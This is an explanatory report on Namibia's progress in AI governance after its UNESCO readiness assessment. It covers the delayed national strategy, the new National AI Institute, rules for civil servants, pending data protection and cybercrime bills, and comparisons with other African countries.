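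He also argues that Namibia should define its ethical principles before it legislates, and that regulation should develop alongside real projects. Namibia already has principles in the Recommendation, though it could still decide which matter most locally. The Task Force had proposed a workable way to develop regulation alongside projects, the regulatory sandbox. A regulator lifts certain rules for a limited time, lets a company test a product under supervision, and then writes permanent rules based on what happened. The Bank of Namibia has used sandboxes for financial technology.

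### Foundations first, or projects first?

These objections reflect a disagreement about whether to build AI systems first or lay the foundations for them first. Amugongo thinks progress comes from building and deploying systems, and notes that OpenAI did not write a readiness assessment before it built ChatGPT. Peters and colleagues defend a "foundation-first" approach, in which institutions, skilled people, data, infrastructure and funding come first so that AI projects last. A July 2026 opinion piece in The Brief takes a similar view, calling the assessment a milestone and arguing that the gaps should guide Namibia's priorities.

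The comparison with OpenAI is weak. An American company could take electricity, fast internet and a large pool of engineers for granted, and it did not have to set rules for a whole country. A clinic with unreliable power can't use a diagnostic system, however good it is. But the case for building foundations first also has a problem, because some of them will take decades and Peters and colleagues do not say which must be in place before projects can start.

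Neither side offers evidence on what countries do after an assessment. The closest evidence comes from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which runs its own AI Landscape Assessments and describes them as a complement to UNESCO's RAM. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of these, completed between 2024 and 2026. UNDP carried them out where governments asked for them and its own country programmes had a use for them, and it does not present the countries as representative. All the countries had an assessment, so the study cannot show whether they did better than they would have without one. UNDP also has an obvious interest in finding such assessments useful.

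UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* reports that in many of the countries UNDP works with, AI is often already arriving through purchases, suppliers' platforms and sector programmes by the time the government assesses its readiness. UNDP argues that an assessment can then show which shortages are holding a country back and where it is becoming dependent on others. For Namibia, this gives Amugongo some support, because if a government waits until every foundation is in place, suppliers will already have made many of the choices for it. It is also a reason to do an assessment, provided that the government acts on the most urgent gaps first.

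One of those gaps in Namibia is the lack of AI procurement laws, yet no account lists procurement rules as a separate recommendation. The assessors may have meant to include them in the wider AI regulations. Ministries could still write their own conditions into contracts without waiting for Parliament to pass either bill.

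## What has Namibia done since the report?

Almost sixteen months after the launch, Namibia has a National AI Institute, and Cabinet has ordered AI rules for civil servants. As far as public reports show, the country still has no national AI strategy, and Parliament has not passed the Data Protection Bill.

### The mistaken launch of February 2025

Some news reports describe Namibia's AI strategy as already in place. IT News Africa's *Nambia Launches National AI Strategy* (2025) described a plan to make the country a hub for "AI for Emerging Economies", with a National AI Council at the top and technical working groups for individual sectors. The Habari Network's *Namibia’s National AI Strategy* (2025) reported much the same on 21 February.

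The strategy in these reports was almost certainly Zambia's. Zambia launched one in November 2024, and the Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* describes the same council and working groups and uses the same phrase about emerging economies. IT News Africa misspelled Namibia throughout and once referred to "Zambia's AI ecosystem". The Habari Network had a very similar sentence with Namibia in Zambia's place, so its writer probably reworked IT News Africa's article and corrected what looked like a mistake.

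This is an inference from the texts, but later statements support it. The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation reported in August 2025 that Namibia was still establishing a strategy. Peters and colleagues, who work for the commission drafting the strategy, wrote in early 2026 that the country "currently lacks" one.

In the meantime, researchers had treated the story as accurate. CIPIT's *National AI Strategies for AI Governance* acknowledged that the strategy was not yet public, but took its main features from the IT News Africa article. It called the decentralised design a strength and contrasted it with Rwanda's more centralised approach. CIPIT also published a post, *Zambia's National AI Strategy*, which describes the same council and working groups, but apparently no one noticed the resemblance.

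CIPIT later rewrote its post on Namibia around the readiness assessment and now refers to a "future" strategy. A note at the end mentions only "additional research and contextual updates", so someone who had relied on the first version would not learn from it that the strategy CIPIT had praised did not exist.

The mix-up may have nothing to do with the invented strategy in the politician's speech that Peters described, since these articles were real.

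### Strategy first, law later

According to Peters and colleagues, the strategy that the AI Working Group is developing should cover finance and cybersecurity as well as regulation, data, infrastructure and expertise. They also expect it to address how Namibia's science system evaluates research and students once AI is in common use.

By early August 2026, the NCRST had begun consultations, according to the ICT minister, Emma Theofelus. ITWeb Africa's *Namibia taps Deloitte for AI*, which reports her statement, gives no date for a draft or a Cabinet decision. It also reports that Namibia had engaged the professional services firm Deloitte & Touche to "spearhead" the strategy framework, but it describes a more modest role, in which a Deloitte delegation met the minister in Windhoek, shared ideas from its AI policy work elsewhere and offered its support.

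Deloitte's role could therefore be anything from paid drafting to informal advice. The difference matters because the talks also covered data centres and "AI factories", and a firm that advises on such projects may have an interest in a strategy that calls for them.

Theofelus said the government would finish the strategy before it introduced legislation. A year earlier, a law had seemed closer. The Brief's *Namibia finalising AI, data security laws* (2025) reported in June that the Speaker of the National Assembly, Saara Kuugongelwa-Amadhila, had listed a draft AI bill among the laws in preparation. In September, Theofelus told Parliament that Namibia was developing an AI Act, according to allAfrica's *AI Law On the Cards* (2025). She was answering Diedrick Vries, an opposition member, who had complained that no comprehensive law covered the government's use of AI. Frans Nghitila, a director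 in her ministry, said the same week that the ministry had already written a draft.

These statements don't necessarily conflict, since the ministry may be holding back its draft until the strategy sets out the principles. This is roughly the order Amugongo wanted. But any delay to the strategy now also delays the rules on transparency, accountability and bias that the assessors recommended.

### The National AI Institute

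Namibia has made faster progress on the institute than on the strategy. Peters and colleagues still called the institute "proposed" in early 2026. The NCRST opened it on 23 September and organised it around gaps identified in the assessment, according to *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026).

The four gaps are probably data, expertise, infrastructure and public awareness, which Peters and colleagues list among the main obstacles in the assessment report. They also list the lack of regulation, but an institute cannot fix that by itself. This choice of four is only a guess, and the NCRST may have grouped the problems differently.

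The institute's budget, staff and legal status will determine how much it can do about any of them, and all three remain unclear. The NCRST's finances give some idea of the scale. The Brief's *NCRST mobilises N$91m to advance science and innovation* (2025) reports that in 2024/25 the commission received N$45 million from the government for operating costs and raised another N$46.1 million through grants, partnerships and sponsorships. That money also supported biotechnology, renewable energy and new businesses. Without its own budget, the institute would have to compete with this work for funding. It might also depend on outside funders, who can end a grant or ask for something other than what Namibia most needs.

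If the institute is a unit of the NCRST, it could start work quickly, but the commission could also redirect its staff or close it. A separate law could give it a board and a clearer claim on public money, but it would have to wait for Parliament to pass that law. The 4IR Task Force wanted the institute to report to the Office of the Prime Minister, which would have given it some independence from the NCRST. The commission now appears to be setting up the institute, writing the strategy that should guide it and funding some of the research the institute might evaluate.

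The NCRST has struggled to build a large facility before. Its national biotechnology laboratory stalled in 2016, and by 2024/25 the commission had got as far as an environmental assessment, a fence and a survey of the site. An AI institute may be easier to start because it can begin in ordinary offices, but it will need specialists and access to powerful computers before it can do much more than coordinate other people's projects.

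The Sixth National Development Plan (2025 to 2031) might help with this. Peters and colleagues report that it calls for an AI research centre and an overhaul of the NCRST. It isn't clear whether the new institute is meant to be that centre or the government will set up a second body.

### Rules for civil servants

Cabinet has told the ICT ministry and the prime minister's office to write an internal policy on how civil servants use AI, according to *Govt AI policy in the works to guide civil servants* (Shiimi, 15 October 2026). This is much narrower than a national AI policy. The government would be acting as an employer and could probably put the rules into effect without an Act of Parliament.

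Such rules could still prevent serious mistakes. For example, an official at a state hospital might paste a patient's file into a public chatbot to get a quick summary. The file may end up on a foreign company's servers, and the summary may contain errors. An internal policy could forbid officials to enter personal data, limit them to approved tools and require them to check the results. It could also require anyone who drafts a speech to open the sources an AI system supplies.

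It would not help a customer whose private bank uses AI to reject a loan, because the bank's staff are not civil servants. The table compares the three AI documents that government bodies are working on.

| Document | Who is writing it | What it would do | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | NCRST and its AI Working Group | Set priorities across government, business and research | Consultations by August 2026 |
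| AI law | ICT ministry | Create legal duties, possibly for companies as well as the state | A draft by September 2025, due to follow the strategy |
| Civil service AI policy | ICT ministry and the prime minister's office | Guide government staff in their use of AI | Cabinet's instruction, by October 2026 |

A different group is responsible for each document, so the groups will have to coordinate. Otherwise the prime minister's office might approve a tool for all ministries that doesn't meet the standards later set in the strategy. The assessors had already found overlapping mandates among these bodies.

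The policy could also fill part of the gap in procurement rules if it covers purchasing. Advice on chatbots alone would not cover a ministry that buys software to rank applications for a state grant. An official using that software might follow every rule on personal data and still be unable to explain the ranking to a rejected applicant.

### Two bills, still unfinished

Three days after the launch of the assessment report, The Brief reported that Theofelus had promised to table the Data Protection Bill in September 2025 (*Namibia’s Data Protection Bill to be tabled in September*, 2025). At the end of September, her ministry was still finalising the bill. In January 2026, it was ready to go back to the cabinet committee on legislation, according to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026). This suggests that the committee had returned an earlier version.

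The committee then approved the bill and the government sent it to the justice ministry for further review, according to the 2026/27 budget papers cited in Kaira's *Cybercrime bill heads to parliament*. By mid-July, Theofelus was again saying that the government was finalising it, according to ITWeb Africa's *Namibia pushes cyber security reforms*. On 2 December, The Brief reported that the bill was due to "advance in Parliament" in February 2027, which could mean its introduction or a later stage of debate. That date is seventeen months after the one Theofelus first gave, and Parliament could still amend the bill or run out of time for it.

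The Cybercrime Bill has followed a similar path. CGTN reported that consultations would resume on 2 February 2026 after months of delay, and the government circulated a new draft that month. The Institute for Public Policy Research's *Submission in respect of the draft Cybercrime Bill 2026* (2026) raised human rights concerns about the draft. The institute also brought together officials, businesses, journalists and activists on 23 February. TechAfrica News' *Experts Warn of Potential Overreach in Namibia’s Draft Cybercrime Legislation* (2026) reports that the concerns included broadly defined offences, intrusive investigative powers and the need for safeguards on privacy and free expression.

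The assessors had asked that any AI rules keep the same two freedoms safe, so passing this bill quickly would not necessarily be progress on their recommendations. If its offences are too broad, a journalist who obtains documents about a flawed government AI system might risk prosecution. According to the budget papers, the bill was expected to go to a validation workshop and then to Parliament within the month, but it was still unfinished in July.

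Namibia signed the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025, according to NAMPA's *Namibia joins global efforts to combat cybercrime*. Signing alone does not create new offences in Namibian law. Until the bill passes, police and courts have to rely on older laws, including the Electronic Transactions Act and the Communications Act.

The ministry cites growing threats as a reason for new legislation. ITWeb Africa reports that the national cyber security team recorded 103,085 threat incidents in the first quarter of 2026. Such counts often include automated attempts that harm nobody, so the figure is weak evidence of how much crime the bill would address.

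### National plans and the slow work on skills and networks

The government's general plans now include AI, but the assessment report can explain little of that. The copies of the Sixth National Development Plan and the National Digital Strategy 2025–2028 that Peters and colleagues cite date from July and early August 2025, shortly before the report's launch. The assessors may have influenced the plans during their work, or they may have found the same problems as the planners independently.

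The digital strategy mainly covers internet access, online public services and digital skills. It calls for digital literacy in the school curriculum and training to prepare young people for technical jobs. These measures would help people use AI, but they do not replace an AI strategy. For example, pupils can learn to use a computer well without learning why an AI system's answer might be wrong or biased.

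The government also launched a national ICT policy on 29 January 2026 and has consulted the industry on a review of its broadband framework, Kaira reports. That review matters because coverage is uneven. The budget papers put 4G coverage at 88.4% of the population, but regional figures range from 99% in Oshana to 49% in Kunene, with 64% in Omaheke and 70% in Kavango West. An online health service could reach nearly everyone in Oshana but only about half the people in Kunene, even if they all had smartphones.

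Progress on internet use will be harder to measure. The same papers show the number of internet users falling from 2.05 million in 2021 to 1.72 million in 2023, while the World Bank's series rose between 2022 and 2023. According to the papers, a change in how services are classified may explain part of the fall. The government needs to choose one measure before it can tell whether cheaper data or new masts have brought more people online.

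The new AI degrees at the Namibia University of Science and Technology were still in preparation at the launch. They seem to have progressed since then, because Peters and colleagues listed them as available about six months later. The laboratory that supports them opened on 5 November 2024 (Bank of Namibia, 2024), well before the assessment report came out. If the first students started a three-year course in 2026, they would finish at the end of 2028, too late to help write the strategy or the first AI law.

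### How other African countries compare

Zimbabwe was in the same UNESCO pilot and, like Namibia, had not finished its assessment report at the end of 2024. Malawi's assessment had at least reached its validation workshop. Zimbabwe now has an AI strategy for 2026–2030, which President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched at Parliament, according to UN Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Unveils 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation*. So a late assessment does not fully explain why Namibia still has no strategy.

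South Africa finished its assessment before Namibia and Zimbabwe did. Its government published a draft AI policy for comment in March 2026 but withdrew it in April, after an internal inquiry confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources. In June, Cabinet approved the withdrawal so that officials could rework the text, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The NCRST could avoid the same problem by having someone open every reference before it publishes a draft.

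Kenya may be the most useful model for turning an assessment into a strategy. The Global Center on AI Governance reports that Kenya drew on its own UNESCO assessment, then held interviews, focus groups, town hall meetings and online surveys before it launched a strategy in March 2025. Some of the resulting recommendations, including plans for AI hubs in special economic zones, have deadlines, but the published accounts of Namibia's recommendations don't mention any deadlines.

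Zambia wrote its strategy first. The Lusaka Times (2026) reports that by June 2026 UNESCO had chosen it to pilot a revised RAM, and that UNESCO's Abdul Lamin warned against mistaking a strategy for institutional readiness. The Global Center had already criticised Zambia for setting goals too ambitious for a plan that ends in 2026. It also questioned how governments that struggle to enforce their existing data protection laws would enforce rules on AI in hospitals and schools. Namibia will face the same enforcement problem once its Data Protection Bill becomes law.
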